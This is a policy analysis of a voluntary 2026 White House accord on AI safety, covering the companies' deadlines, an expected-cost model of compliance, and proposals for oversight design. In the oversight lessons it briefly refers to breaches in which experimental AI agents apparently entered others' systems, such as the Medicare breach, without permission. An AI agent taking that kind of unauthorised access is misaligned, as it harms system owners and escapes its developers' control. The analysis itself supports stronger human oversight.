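On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

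The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the task force in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column below is an inference about the least a reluctant company could do and still claim to have kept its word.

| Deadline | Commitment | Minimal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team |
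| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract with a narrow scope |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write down current practice |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments | Propose a date |

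The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will probably meet most of their deadlines, because doing so is easy and missing one would be embarrassing. We would therefore learn little from this about whether a company would delay a profitable model after a bad audit.

In the model of repeated dealings, a company that loses nothing from conflict will not keep cooperating, however patient it is. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", and the task force's leaders warned in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that their first official meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules. The task force does plan a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. It has until about 12 February 2027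 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

The possibility of future regulation can deter a company as a penalty would. Suppose an audit finds a problem, and fixing it would delay a model at a cost of $300 million. Ignoring the audit would cost the company $100 million in lost trust and make binding regulation 15 percentage points more likely. If regulation would cost the company $2 billion, the expected cost of ignoring the audit is $400 million, so the company fixes the problem. If Congress loses interest and ignoring the audit makes regulation only 5 points more likely, the expected cost falls to $200 million, and the company releases the model without the fix.

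Voluntary terms may therefore last only as long as companies expect something worse to replace them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. That possibility strengthens the Accord for now. Waymo's record is consistent with this view. It agreed to the storm pause in San Francisco while California was reviewing its freeway permit, but refused a smaller pause when Austin's school district, which could only issue tickets, asked for one.

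### Lessons for designing oversight

Developers should have to notify the owner of an affected system within days of finding a breach, even if their account is incomplete and nobody was hurt. In the Medicare case, OpenAI spent at least 29 days preparing a fuller account, and under SB 53's definition it probably could have stayed silent. The best objection is that a company searching billions of runs will find many odd events, and officials could get more reports than they can handle. A narrower trigger, such as entering somebody else's system without permission, would reduce the number of reports. OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half, so governments would also need a contact point staffed at all hours.

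Outside testing should begin before a company lets a powerful model act on the open internet, including in its own experiments. Both the Medicare breach and the visa applications happened at that stage. Developers would reasonably reply that they run experiments constantly and that no government institute could examine them all. Giving outsiders access to unreleased models also adds another place they could be stolen from. Testing the containment system a company uses for all its experiments might be more practical than testing each model.

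Regulators need penalties between a warning and a ban, like California's order keeping Waymo off freeways. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be an order to disconnect agents from the internet or limit a model to approved customers. Such an order is harder to enforce than a freeway restriction, which any highway patrol officer can check, and it fails once a company has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

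The Southaven case supports giving outside groups a right to sue, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, because the NAACP continued the dispute in court after the state regulator had sided with xAI. Companies can object that rivals and committed opponents would use lawsuits to harass them. A bigger problem is access to information. The NAACP was suing over turbines that anyone could see with a drone, but a group that can't see what happens inside an AI company would need a right to information before a right to sue would help it much.

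Congress should also be wary of removing state powers before a federal agency has powers of its own. Texas's eight-year gap is the clearest example of the risk, and the 2025 moratorium would have risked a longer one. Still, the case for preemption is stronger for AI models than for robotaxis. Waymo can follow one set of rules in Phoenix and another in San Francisco, but a developer would struggle to train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country. This is a good argument for a national standard on how companies build and test models. It is much weaker against state deadlines for reporting incidents, which a company can meet without changing the model, and it barely applies to a county's rules on gas turbines.
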